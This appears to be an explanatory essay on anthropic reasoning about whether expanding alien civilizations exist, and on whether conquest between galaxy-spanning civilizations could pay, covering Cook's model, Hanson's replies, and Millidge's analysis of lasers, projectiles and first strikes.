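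Cook's three priors, or sets of starting beliefs, differ only in the number of hard steps. The "bullish" prior gives a roughly 70% chance that there are none, which makes life common. The median is one step under the "balanced" prior and three under the "bearish" one. Cook chose the balanced prior so that the implied number of civilizations would resemble that in *Dissolving the Fermi paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. They revisited the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as how often life begins. Researchers had usually multiplied single best guesses, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges of published guesses. They got a median of about 0.3 contactable civilizations in our galaxy and a 38% chance that nobody else exists in the observable universe. Cook's balanced prior is slightly more pessimistic,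 with a median of about one civilization ever arising in a volume the size of the observable universe.

Cook updates these beliefs on four facts. Humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years, it will remain habitable for about another billion, and we see no grabby civilizations. In case such civilizations are hard to see, Cook repeats every calculation with a weaker version of the last fact, that we are not inside any grabby civilization's territory.

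For each possible world, the model counts the civilizations that share our observations:

N = (number that would arise at our date on a planet like ours) × g,

where g is Olson's formula for the share of space that expansion has left untouched. When the evidence is an empty sky, g is the share that even the light of grabby civilizations has not reached. The two factors pull against each other. Easier evolution increases the first, but past a certain point somebody's light has reached everywhere and g falls to zero. Between 16% of the starting probability (on the bearish prior) and 44% (on the bullish one) lies in worlds so full that nobody could see an empty sky at our date. Every rule eliminates those worlds.

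SIA then multiplies the prior probability of each world by N, while SSA multiplies it by N divided by the size of the reference class. Cook tries two reference classes. The narrower one, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, contains only observers in civilizations that have not yet expanded. The wider one includes all observers, so it consists mostly of the inhabitants of expanding civilizations.

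The probability that we are alone in the observable universe comes out as follows:

| Rule | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of rule matters far more than the choice of prior. Cook also ran the model with flat priors, which treat all values (or all orders of magnitude) of each quantity as equally likely, and found the same pattern.

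Cook describes the world that best fitted the evidence out of a million drawn at random. It has five hard steps averaging 75 billion years each, and no advanced life around red dwarfs. About 7,000 grabby civilizations arise per observable universe, or about 300 in the region Earth could affect, and they already hold 22% of space. The chance that light from one of them reaches Earth in the next century is about one in twenty million, and the median wait is 1.5 billion years. This world fits best under SSA as well as SIA. SSA still favours our being alone, because the many possible empty worlds together outweigh the few crowded ones that fit well.

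### Why SIA predicts neighbours but a smaller role for Earth

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) applied SIA more narrowly. They counted only civilizations at the human stage, because the inhabitants of vast future civilizations would otherwise have far outnumbered all other observers. In their model, the number of human-stage civilizations that see what we see is proportional to the rate at which such civilizations appear, times the share of space that nobody has filled.

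This has an unwelcome implication for humanity. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours appear and q the share of them that go on to expand. The unfilled share of space is then exp(−γqK), where K depends on the speed of expansion and the time available. If every order of magnitude of γ is equally likely at the start, adding up over all of them gives

∫ γ × exp(−γqK) × (dγ/γ) = 1/(qK).

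So under SIA, we divide the prior probability of each value of q, the chance that a civilization like ours expands, by q, because worlds in which civilizations rarely expand leave room for more observers like us. If you started by treating every order of magnitude of q between 1% and 100% as equally likely, your average estimate of q would fall from about 21% to about 5%. Cook finds the same effect, which Katja Grace had described in 2010 as the SIA doomsday argument. In Cook's best-fitting world, only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage become grabby.

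The two effects of SIA push the chance of conflict in opposite directions. Neighbours become nearly certain, but an expanding civilization from Earth becomes less likely to meet another, because Earth may never produce one. If it doesn't, other civilizations will take most of the space that it could have had.

The doomsday effect disappears if expanding civilizations simulate their own early history. There would then be more observers like us in worlds where civilizations often expand, and the extra factor of q cancels the division by q. Such simulations could easily outnumber real histories, since Cook estimates that an expanding civilization could match the number of real human-like observers by spending a hundred-million-billionth of its resources on simulations for one second. Allowing for simulations hardly changes the probability that we are alone, which never rises above 0.2% under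 SIA.

SIA can also favour a crowded universe from very pessimistic starting points. Suppose somebody gives a crowded universe odds of only one in a million, but it would contain a billion times as many observers like us. SIA turns those odds into a thousand to one in favour. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) uses only try-once steps and a deliberately low estimate of how often life begins, and still finds the universe crowded after applying SIA. It estimates that an expanding civilization from Earth would get about 5% of the space it could reach, and others would reach the rest first. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), following a suggestion from Ord, examines how SIA changes earlier estimates of what astronomers might find, and also supports the existence of other expanding civilizations.

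That robustness could be as much a reason to doubt the rule as to accept it. The inference overrides almost any evidence about how hard it is for life to start, so it is only as trustworthy as the principle behind it, which philosophers dispute.

### Weighing decisions instead of probabilities

Cook prefers to avoid the choice between SIA and SSA by using anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011. A large enough universe contains exact copies of you in the same situation, and they decide whatever you decide. You can therefore ask how much your decision would matter across all the copies in each possible world, instead of asking which world you are probably in.

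Cook weights each world by its prior probability, multiplied by the number of your copies living in civilizations that will later expand and by what is at stake for each copy. That stake depends on your ethics. A total utilitarian wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, so the stake is the volume of space that the copy's civilization will eventually hold. An average utilitarian wants the highest average wellbeing, so the stake is that civilization's share of all the space that civilizations hold.

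Total utilitarians should then act as if other expanding civilizations almost certainly exist, with about 40 per affectable universe. The weight on being alone is 0.2% under all three priors. Average utilitarians should act as if they are probably alone, with weights of 70%, 89% and 94% respectively, because their civilization would be responsible for nearly everybody's wellbeing in an empty universe but for very little of it in a crowded one.

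Forty is far fewer than the 300 or so in the best-fitting world under SIA. Having many copies increases a total utilitarian's influence, but crowding leaves each civilization with less space, so the worlds with the most weight balance the number of copies against the space each one gets. In one such world that Cook describes, about 90% of civilizations become grabby but only 150 arise per observable universe, and Earth's civilization would get almost a third of the space in our future. The median wait before we could see a neighbour there is 20 billion years.

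A total utilitarian could believe that we are probably alone and still choose policies as if we were not, so the figure of 40 is not an estimate of how many civilizations exist. The method also assumes that you should count the effects of your copies' actions as well as your own. A total utilitarian who counts only the effects they cause themselves should instead put most weight on being alone, because their descendants would hold the most space in a universe with no competitors.

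### Cook's models of conflict and trade

So far, each world's weight assumes that civilizations leave one another alone. Cook adds two toy models to see what happens if they interact.

In the conflict model, there is a probability p that every civilization keeps to its own territory. Otherwise they all fight for everything. A civilization's chance of winning is proportional to the space it holds, the winner ends up with all the space it could have reached had it been alone, and everyone else loses everything. A civilization's expected holding is therefore

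p × A + (1 − p) × (A/S) × M,

where A is the space it settles in peace, M is what it would have settled alone, and S is the total that all civilizations settle.

Suppose, for example, that fifty equal civilizations fill the whole affectable universe and travel at half the speed of light. In peace, each settles 2% of the space. Alone, each could have reached an eighth of it, or 12.5%, because the volume within range is proportional to the cube of the speed. If war is certain, each has a one-in-fifty chance of winning that 12.5%, so its expected share is 0.25%. This is seven eighths less than it would have held in peace, because the winner cannot reach most of the territory the losers leave behind.

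In an empty universe, the same civilization would get its 12.5% regardless of p. A total utilitarian should therefore give more weight to worlds without neighbours as war becomes more likely, and should act as if there were no neighbours if war is likely enough.

Trade has the opposite effect. In Cook's second model, an average utilitarian civilization can spend resources on behalf of a neighbour and receive x times their value in return. The share of settled space offering a return better than x is e^(−kx), so a smaller k means better returns. With k = 1, about 37% of settled space offers a profitable trade and 14% offers one that at least doubles the resources spent. With k = 0.1, those shares are 90% and 82%. If returns are high enough, having neighbours increases how much an average utilitarian can influence, which shifts weight from being alone to having neighbours. Cook limits trade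 to the affectable universe but notes that even this may be too generous, since a trade might require sending a message and getting an answer.

Cook calls the conflict scenario contrived, and both models are meant to show the direction of an effect. They leave out most of what could happen between two civilizations, such as a war along one border, a truce, a threat that works, or trade between rivals that are also arming. Most importantly, they omit suffering. In the conflict model, the worst outcome for a civilization is ending up with nothing, but a war could have a much worse outcome if one side creates suffering to carry out a threat.

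Including suffering can reverse the conclusion. If, in the example with fifty civilizations, a choice made on Earth could turn certain war into certain peace, it would be worth 2% − 0.25% = 1.75% of the affectable universe to Earth's civilization in resources alone. If the war would also cause suffering of size D, the choice is worth 1.75% + D, and the limit on territory does not limit how bad D could be. In an empty universe the same choice is worth nothing, as there is no war to prevent. So a high chance of conflict gives someone choosing a bargaining policy a reason to concentrate on worlds with neighbours. Cook gets the opposite result by measuring influence in resources and assuming that decisions matter equally in war and in peace.

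Conversely, a conflict could destroy resources without leaving anyone to suffer. In an appendix, Cook considers false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. A civilization might trigger it as a scorched-earth tactic. With the settings Cook uses, it would eventually consume about half the universe even if only one civilization in a thousand triggered it.

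### The dispute with Hanson

Under SSA with the narrower reference class, Cook's conclusion contradicts Hanson and colleagues', although both use the same class. Cook thinks the cause may be an error in how Hanson and colleagues combined two comparisons. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth's timing with that of planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years. But they argue that humanity is early by comparing it with civilizations on every kind of planet, including planets that last thousands of times longer.

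Cook argues that we can consistently compare ourselves with civilizations on short-lived planets or with those on all planets, but that we can't mix the two comparisons. Among short-lived planets, three to eight hard steps fit Earth's history well, but humanity is not especially early, because star formation is declining and all civilizations on such planets will have appeared within about the next 50 billion years. Among all planets, our date fits best if there were few hard steps or if no planet stays habitable for very long. In Cook's example, planets habitable for 5 billion years and planets habitable for 100 billion are equally common. A single hard step then best explains why we arose on the shorter-lived kind.

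Hanson replied in July 2022, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, that the example only restates the original puzzle. The example has no expanding civilizations and so no deadline, and without a deadline one does have to give up either the hard steps or the long-lived planets. Hanson also objected to Cook's priors. Cook's median for the longest time that any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion, and Cook's medians for the number of hard steps are only zero, one and three. Hanson argued that a model that nearly excludes both many steps and long-lived planets from the start cannot show that the two are incompatible.

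Hanson then separated two reasons why our short-lived planet is evidence against long-lived planets being habitable. The first is that if they are habitable, there are more habitable planets in total and ours is less typical. This effect is modest, because raising the maximum lifetime a hundredfold makes our planet ten times less typical. The second is the hard-steps rule, which makes a planet lasting 4,000 times longer at least 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization. This effect is much larger, but Hanson argued that a deadline cancels it.

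In reply, Cook agreed that the original prior was naive because it left out reasons to expect more hard steps that are unrelated to the time Earth has left, such as the apparent difficulty of particular evolutionary transitions. But Cook stood by the complaint about mixing comparisons, and argued that a deadline cancels the second effect only partly. Suppose planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill the universe at 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as a planet like Earth. With six hard steps, its chance is 3⁶, or about 730, times higher, so humanity still looks unusual. Even if the deadline were only a billion years from now, long-lived planets would have had about twice as long as Earth.

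Both are partly right about the deadline, which explains some but not all of our earliness. They disagree more about how probable worlds with a deadline are. Hanson and colleagues fit the rate to our date, which puts their model inside the narrow range where the universe is filling up but still has room for us. Cook spreads the difficulty of each step over twenty orders of magnitude, and in most of that range either nobody expands or space filled up long ago. Applying SSA then rules out the full universes and leaves mostly empty ones. No observation has yet narrowed the difficulty enough to show whose starting point is better.

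### What turns on red dwarfs

Whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life makes almost no difference to the probability that we are alone under SIA, but could be decisive under SSA. Cook tested the effect under SSA by replacing the prior on how long planets can stay habitable with one centred on 500 billion years. The probability that we are alone fell from 85% to about 58%. Even with that prior, updating on the date at which we exist partly favoured shorter habitable periods, raising the probability of a maximum below 10 billion years from 0.3% to 55%.

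In a stricter test, Cook required the longest-lived habitable planets to last at least 30 billion years and used flat priors for everything else. These priors made any number of hard steps from one to thirty equally likely, which partly answers Hanson's objection to the priors. The probability that we are alone was 59% if we take the absence of visible aliens as evidence, and 40% if we know only that we are outside any alien civilization's territory. Under SSA, the result that we are probably alone is therefore sensitive to these assumptions.

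### Later estimates

Maxime Riché's *Other civilizations would recover 84+% of our cosmic resources* (2025) is the most detailed later comparison of published estimates of how densely expanding civilizations fill the universe. It treats Finnveden's estimate as conservative and Cook's as the best guess. Riché estimates that if Earth's descendants never left home, other civilizations would take 64% of the space those descendants would have settled, based on Finnveden's figures, or 84%, based on Cook's. Both percentages depend on taking credit for the decisions of one's exact copies. Riché finds the idea that others would take most of the space largely incorrect for somebody who counts only their own causal influence.

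On the higher figure, only 16% of that territory would stay empty if humans never settled it. Riché mentions that the figures could be too low if another intelligent species evolves on Earth after humans and settles the same space, or too high if resources decay before latecomers arrive. Riché took the distributions from the published graphs of the 2019 and 2022 models, so the underlying evidence is no newer than those models.

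Specialists still disagree about whether we are alone in the affectable universe, the part of the universe we could ever influence. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill thought it reasonable to put a 90% probability on aliens settling the star systems that humanity would otherwise settle. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone, though he called the alternative quite plausible.

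The table below shows the chances of a meeting implied by Cook's results, assuming Earth's descendants expand. Where it gives three numbers, they are for the bullish, balanced and bearish priors. The SSA and average utilitarian figures are upper limits, because they give the chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe, and some of those civilizations would be too far away ever to meet. The last two rows are decision weights, not probabilities.

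| Assumption | Chance of a meeting if Earth's descendants expand | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's rank is random (Hanson and colleagues) | Taken for granted, in roughly a billion years | Several hard steps and habitable long-lived planets |
| SIA (Cook) | Nearly certain | Accepting SIA; it also makes Earth less likely to expand |
| SSA, civilizations that have not expanded (Cook) | At most 36%, 15% or 8% | Whether long-lived planets are habitable |
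| The same, with flat priors and some planets habitable for at least 30 billion years (Cook) | At most 41%, or 60% if aliens might be hard to see | How hard the steps are |
| SSA, all observers (Cook) | At most 32%, 11% or 5% | Whether expanding civilizations simulate observers like us |
| Total utilitarian weights (Cook) | Act as if nearly certain, with about 40 civilizations per affectable universe | Counting the decisions of copies; resource losses from war lower the weight |
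| Average utilitarian weights (Cook) | Act as if at most 30%, 11% or 6% | Gains from trade raise the weight |

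## Whether one civilization could conquer another

When two expanding civilizations meet, whether they fight over territory should depend largely on how the cost of attacking compares with the cost of defending. Suppose a galaxy's resources are worth V and its owner spends a share d of them on defence. If an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender in order to win, conquest costs k × d × V and gains V at most, so it pays only when

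k × d < 1.

War is defence-dominant when attackers need far more resources than defenders to win. If they need a hundred times as much, for example, a civilization that devotes 1% of its resources to defence has little to fear from a neighbour that only wants territory. Borders should then become stable soon after the two civilizations meet, although a civilization that cannot conquer its neighbour might still threaten it.

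The most detailed attempt to judge this balance is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A mature civilization occupies each galaxy and uses the energy of all its stars, within the known laws of physics. The short distance favours the attacker, so if defence wins here, it should also win between galaxies that are further apart. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and that the war would last millions or even billions of years and leave both sides poorer. Millidge does not estimate k, and warns that some of the physics may be wrong. Some of it is wrong, but the errors weaken the argument less than one might expect.

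### Lasers

In this scenario each star has a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors that captures most of the star's light. Lasers powered by all the Dyson spheres in Andromeda could put about 10³⁵ watts on a region of the Milky Way a few hundred kilometres across. Nothing travels faster than light, so the defenders couldn't know the lasers had been fired until the beams reached them. They wouldn't learn much from seeing the lasers being built either, since a peaceful civilization might use the same equipment to send power between stars.

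Millidge writes that the beam could vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis in a 2026 video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes it a few microseconds. Both figures are too short. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, so the time needed is

10³² J / 10³⁵ W = 10⁻³ s,

or about a millisecond. The slip makes no difference to the conclusion. Earth would have no chance either way, and the real limit on the weapon is aim.

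Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict how stars and planets will move over those 5 million years, but not how anything with an engine will. If a space habitat changes its velocity by one kilometre per second just after the light they aim by leaves it, it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position when the beam arrives. If the attackers spread all 10³⁵ watts over a circle of that radius to be sure of a hit, each square metre receives about 1.3 watts, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight at Earth's orbit. If they keep the beam narrow and sweep the circle at a thousand spots per second, the sweep takes trillions of years.

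Laser beams also spread as they travel. sgeos (2026), in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, gives the standard formula for the width of the spot:

s ≈ 1.22 × λ × L / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres wide, D comes to about 100 million kilometres, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge had expected a few thousand kilometres to be enough. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, caught this mistake but overcorrected, demanding an array at least a thousand times wider than the formula requires.

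sgeos concludes that even a planet-sized laser would be ineffective between galaxies, because its beam would be 20 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. That is a slip too. The formula gives 2.9 billion metres, which is 0.02 of that distance. With Millidge's 10³⁵ watts behind it, such a beam would still deliver enough energy to destroy Earth within minutes. Spreading therefore makes the weapon harder to build without making planets safe from it.

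Another objection in the critique is that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take up to about 100,000 years. The delay would prevent quick changes of target, but an attacker could still plan a first strike long in advance and have each laser fire on a schedule.

### Projectiles

An attacker can hit moving targets with projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light and steer as they approach. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, equivalent to 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile doesn't need a warhead. For example, an attacker in Andromeda can aim a projectile at a broad region of the Milky Way. The projectile surveys the region during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, then homes in on a particular habitat. Close to the target, it might break up into a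 cloud of smaller weapons, each with its own engine.

Steering comes at the price of surprise. By the formula for warning time given earlier, a projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9 times the speed of light gives at most

(0.1 / 0.9) × 2.5 million ≈ 278,000 years

of warning. (Millidge and Wiblin both say 250,000.) An attacker who pushes the speed up to 0.99 cuts the warning to about 25,000 years but pays nearly five times as much energy per kilogram.

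The defender gets that much time only if it notices the launch, and an industrial galaxy has enough activity to hide one. A defender that first sees the projectile when it is a light year away has 41 days of warning, and one that first sees it at a light hour has under seven minutes. Millidge therefore proposes placing telescopes, radar and outposts hundreds of thousands of light years out, where anything large and fast stands out against nearly empty space. Attackers would respond with cold, dark projectiles that radiate their heat away from the target. Millidge thinks this contest between detection and concealment favours the defender but doesn't claim to have settled the question, and much of the case for defence depends on it.

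Once the defender has found a projectile, stopping it takes few resources. Space is so empty that a small push sideways will make the projectile miss everything, and a laser can supply that push by boiling off part of the projectile's surface. The laser can also blind the projectile's sensors so that it can't correct its course.

The anonymous critique counts this against Millidge, arguing that the push must be substantial. It estimates that moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course during the final light hour takes about 10²⁰ joules. But the attacker had to supply the projectile's kinetic energy of about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still uses roughly a million times less energy. Without sensors well in front of the target, the defender would have only about a tenth of the time and would have to push about ten times as hard, but would still have a very large advantage.

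Millidge also suggests laying dust minefields along the likely approaches. Millidge (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, calculates that hitting a one-gram clump of matter would be catastrophic for a high-speed probe. Putting one gram in front of every square metre of the Milky Way's face would take about 350 million times the mass of the Sun, perhaps half a percent of the mass of all the galaxy's stars. A defender could therefore mine only selected approaches, or would use thinner dust to make incoming weapons glow and then destroy them with lasers.

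### Invasion fleets

To occupy a galaxy, an attacker has to stop there. Lasers or magnetic launchers at home can accelerate a fleet, but there is no friendly equipment at the other end to slow it down. If it brakes with rockets, it has to carry the fuel, and the mass needed at the start of braking for each unit of mass that arrives is

((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u),

where v is the speed of travel and u the speed of the exhaust. At 0.9 times the speed of light, a perfect rocket whose exhaust is pure light needs 4.4 kilograms for each kilogram delivered. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, the figure is about 2.5 million kilograms.

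Magnetic sails avoid the fuel problem, as the anonymous critique notes, because they slow a ship by dragging on thin gas, but they don't make the fleet any harder to see. A braking rocket points its exhaust at the defenders, a sail radiates in all directions, and either manoeuvre could last thousands of years. The ships are also more delicate than projectiles, since they have to set up a working military industry on arrival. The defenders already have their industry in place, and the invaders' reinforcements are millions of years away.

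Millidge therefore expects invasion only late in a war, after long bombardment has opened gaps in the sensor network. The invaders would probably be small self-replicating probes that settle in the wreckage, multiply, and fight from inside the galaxy, where the delays are short. Until then the attacker fires mostly without knowing what it has hit, because the results of the first salvo take millions of years to become visible at home.

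Settling an empty galaxy is much easier than conquering an occupied one, which should make borders stable. Millidge calculated in 2026 that launching trillions of 50-tonne probes would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. Many probes would fail, but one survivor per cluster of galaxies could be enough.

### What safety costs

Millidge's ideal defender lives away from stars, in billions of mobile habitats. It strips the stars of their hydrogen to give each habitat enough fusion fuel for billions of years, and the habitats change course at random every few thousand years. It treats anything that cannot move, such as a power station at the galaxy's central black hole, as expendable. It keeps spare factories cold and unused on obscure orbits, places duplicate sensors and lasers across the whole galaxy, and ensures that some weapons for striking back would survive an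 attack. It also has to track every sizeable lump of matter in its territory, in case an enemy probe is replicating there.

A civilization has to scatter before any enemy appears, because lasers leave no time to do it once an attack begins. Scattering wastes energy compared with building Dyson spheres, and it limits how well the civilization can think, because signals take longer to cross a mind that occupies a large volume.

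These drawbacks leave a gap in the argument. If the most efficient megastructures are too cumbersome to dodge attacks, a civilization must choose between output and safety. Suppose dispersal reduces a galaxy's potential output by 30%. The owner is then safe from conquest but has given up as much as a serious war might have destroyed. In the condition at the start of this section, k may be very large while d is also large. Some civilizations might risk building the efficient structures anyway, and those would be worth attacking.

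The critique also objects to two particular defences. Millidge suggests sheltering from lasers behind a black hole, but a black hole bends passing light so that it converges on the far side, which could make the light at the shelter more intense. This idea should probably be dropped. The critique also points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. This matters less, because the habitats only have to move before the beam arrives, even if they can be seen.

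### A patchwork of galaxies

Wiblin argues that if defence beats offence, each galaxy would belong to whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only to maximize paperclips would make more of them by converting and guarding its own galaxy than by invading another. The division of resources would then depend almost entirely on a land grab lasting a few million years in any one galaxy. Wiblin contrasts this with the dark forest of science fiction, where every civilization fears destruction by every other.

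Some people in the presentation's audience doubted that anyone could predict war so far ahead. Early designers pictured aircraft as boats in the sky, and a list of weapons limited to lasers, projectiles and ships might look as dated to a mature civilization. Millidge says explicitly that wormholes or faster-than-light travel would overturn the analysis. Surprises within known physics could help either side, so this objection is a reason to be less confident in the analysis, but it doesn't suggest that attackers would win.

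Another objection was that a civilization with a billion-year head start could send more weapons than the defender could handle. The anonymous critique similarly objects that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which determines much of the result. If deflecting a projectile really takes a million times fewer resources than launching it, even a thousandfold advantage in resources won't be enough. But that ratio applies only to projectiles the defender has seen. A large enough salvo could win by blinding the defender's sensors first, and neither Millidge nor Wiblin estimates how large it would have to be.

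### Massed forces at a border

Hanson (2022), in *An Alien War Nightmare*, describes how one mature civilization could defeat another by attacking. He agrees with Millidge that long-range beams are useful only against predictable targets, so battles go to whichever side has more military resources near the point of conflict. If a civilization cooperates better with itself than with strangers, it expects trouble mainly at its outer borders and will want to send resources there.

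The civilization that takes a larger share of its interior's resources, or moves them to the border faster, could eventually have overwhelming force there. The other side might then flee or surrender without a fight, and the attacker could move on to the next region with its forces intact.

The condition k × d < 1 assumes that the attacker uses up its forces in winning, and this assumption is a more serious problem for Millidge's conclusion than any error in the physics. If the defenders give way, one army can take galaxy after galaxy and lose very little on each. Suppose k is 100 and every galaxy devotes 1% of its resources to defence. The attacker then needs a force that takes a whole galaxy's resources to build. Using up that force to capture a single galaxy would make no sense, but a civilization that owns a million galaxies can build it with a millionth of its resources. The defender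 then has to rely on the difficulty of bringing so much force to one place and on its own ability to send reinforcements.

Hanson thinks that moving resources in bulk at more than about 2% of the speed of light may be extremely expensive. Expansion can go much faster because it relies on tiny seeds that grow from local material, but an army has to bring its mass along. Over the roughly 100 billion years before dark energy isolates clusters of galaxies, an advance at that pace would cover

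0.02 × 100 billion = 2 billion light years.

If the galaxy counts given earlier are roughly right, territories in the grabby aliens model have radii between about 280 million and 1.9 billion light years. An attacker could overrun most of them in the time available, so Hanson thinks young civilizations might see such an advance as a threat to their existence.

The simple calculation leaves out the expansion of space, however. Ord's limit for light leaving now is 16.5 billion light years, so an advance at 2% of light speed can never get further than

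0.02 × 16.5 billion = 330 million light years

in today's distances, a sixth of the simple figure. That would be enough to take more than half of the smallest territories, but an attack from one side would take only about 2% of the largest. To overrun one of those completely, the attacker would have to advance at nearly a quarter of the speed of light. The same limit applies to the build-up of forces, because resources more than 330 million light years behind a border could never reach it at that pace. So with constant dark energy, Hanson's scenario threatens small civilizations with conquest and large ones with the loss of a strip along the border. If the cosmic acceleration faded, the simple figure would be closer to the truth.

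For the nightmare to happen, Hanson says five conditions would have to hold together:

- civilizations plan as a whole for the very long term
- they can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but cannot easily turn them back to peaceful uses
- defence has only a small advantage over attack
- governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send the proceeds to the border
- governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when it faces overwhelming force

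The last two conditions are in tension. A government that can tax billions of star systems for hundreds of millions of years could probably also order its border regions to stand firm, or build defences that cannot surrender. The combination looks less likely than either condition alone, though taxing loyal, distant regions may be easier than making doomed ones fight. Millidge's analysis, if it is right, rules out the third condition. All five conditions would hold together only in a rather special case.

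Fear could cause much of the damage even if some of the conditions failed. A civilization has to decide how much to send to its borders long before it knows anything about its neighbours, and perhaps before it has seen any aliens. If it thinks a neighbour of equal size might arrive with 60% of its resources devoted to its military, it needs to devote 60/k percent of its own to be safe. That is 60% if defence has no advantage (k = 1) and 3% if k is 20. If two civilizations that have prepared like this meet, neither dares to attack, and both have spent a large part of their wealth on weapons that they cannot convert back. On Hanson's account, those resources could otherwise have supported far more peaceful lives.

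This kind of waste can occur even if planners only believe that attack might be easy, and they may have no way to check. They could learn something about k by testing their weapons on themselves, but they wouldn't learn what their neighbour has invented. A civilization could safely spend much less if it could prove that defence is strong, using physics that any other mature civilization would also know.

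Where three civilizations meet, two could join forces against the third and share its territory, even if all three are equally strong. In that case, the lone defender holds out only if k is more than 2. Hanson expects civilizations to make themselves seem similar to their neighbours in order to attract allies.

### Striking a young civilization first

None of these protections helps a species that still lives on one planet. Millidge and Wiblin both stress that any galaxy-spanning civilization nearby could destroy humanity now, because everybody lives on Earth and its orbit is predictable. A telescope array in Andromeda, if it were about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, could pick out features on Earth one kilometre across. Life here has been visible from space for hundreds of millions of years, and both writers take its survival as evidence that no hostile civilization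 of this kind is close to us.

The strength of that evidence depends on the anthropic assumptions discussed earlier. People on destroyed planets can't consider the question, so every observer finds that their planet has survived. Under SIA, survival is still evidence against hostile neighbours, because a galaxy with many of them would contain fewer observers. Under SSA, it may be only very weak evidence.

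Hanson doubts that a grabby civilization would have any reason to fight a young one, because the gap in power would be so large. It might even benefit from preserving the young civilization, though being studied might be unpleasant for those preserved. An expanding civilization would want to know how aliens behave before it met its equals, and the few young civilizations it had come across would be some of its only evidence.

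The case for a first strike is stronger between civilizations that are closer in power. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compares it with the early Cold War, when some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to be dangerous. The argument was that if war is inevitable and weapons keep getting more destructive, it seems better to fight now. Korhonen argues that this reasoning fails between civilizations for much the same reason it failed on Earth. There is no point in destroying a civilization that could never hurt the attacker, and any civilization that might become dangerous may also be able to retaliate.

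To escape punishment, the attacker has to get four things right. It must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and be correct that no third party will step in. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance of punishment is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

At 90% certainty, the chance is 0.34. The formula simplifies by treating the four as independent, though bad intelligence would make all of them less likely.

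The attacker's information would be old by the time its attack arrived. Korhonen estimates that even with a million civilizations in our galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so at least 400 years would pass between a signal leaving the victim and an attack arriving. In that time the victim might build colonies beyond the attacker's reach. A few survivors could be enough for revenge. At 1% annual growth, 5,000 people would become 7 billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly gives a little over 700), which is still a short respite for a civilization that attacked to secure its distant future. The apparent victim might also be a decoy that an older civilization had set up to expose aggressors.

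Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, draws a different comparison with the Cold War and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that space offers no fortifications, that attacks could come from any direction without warning, and that the victim might never learn who was responsible. Deterrence works only if the victim can survive and knows whom to hit. Branwen expects war in space to resemble a nuclear exchange, which could decide a war at once, more than a conventional war, in which a country can lose ground and regroup.

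Branwen and Korhonen disagree mainly about whether anybody survives to retaliate. Branwen's account is more convincing for a species on one planet, and Korhonen's is more convincing once the population has spread to thousands of moving habitats. Wiblin thinks humanity could put backups on random orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years, so the most dangerous period might be brief. Distant aliens would also struggle to exploit it, because an observer 10,000 light years away would not see it begin until long after it had ended.

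Korhonen's 18.5% alone doesn't show that a first strike is foolish. A frightened civilization would compare it with the chance that its neighbour will attack if left alone. If it put that chance at 50%, it might still strike, particularly if it expected to survive retaliation. Korhonen thinks a civilization is most likely to reason this way when it can build interstellar weapons but is confined to a single star system, so that it could lose everything in one attack. Humanity may soon fit that description. A one-tonne probe at three quarters of the speed of light carries the energy of 11 billion tonnes of TNT, more than all the nuclear weapons on Earth, so aliens might reasonably mistake a scientific mission for an attack. Korhonen therefore advises caution in designing such missions.

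### Wars within a galaxy

Most of the defender's advantage comes from distance, so it shrinks when the enemy is nearby. If the gunners are 10 light years from the habitat that changed its velocity by one kilometre per second, their information is only 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. The habitat must then be within about four times the distance from Earth to the Sun of where they expected it. The output of one Sun-like star, spread over that area, would deliver about 300 watts per square metre, or a fifth of the sunlight at Earth's orbit. The combined output of several stars could make the area deadly, and the gunners could try again after 20 years instead of 5 million.

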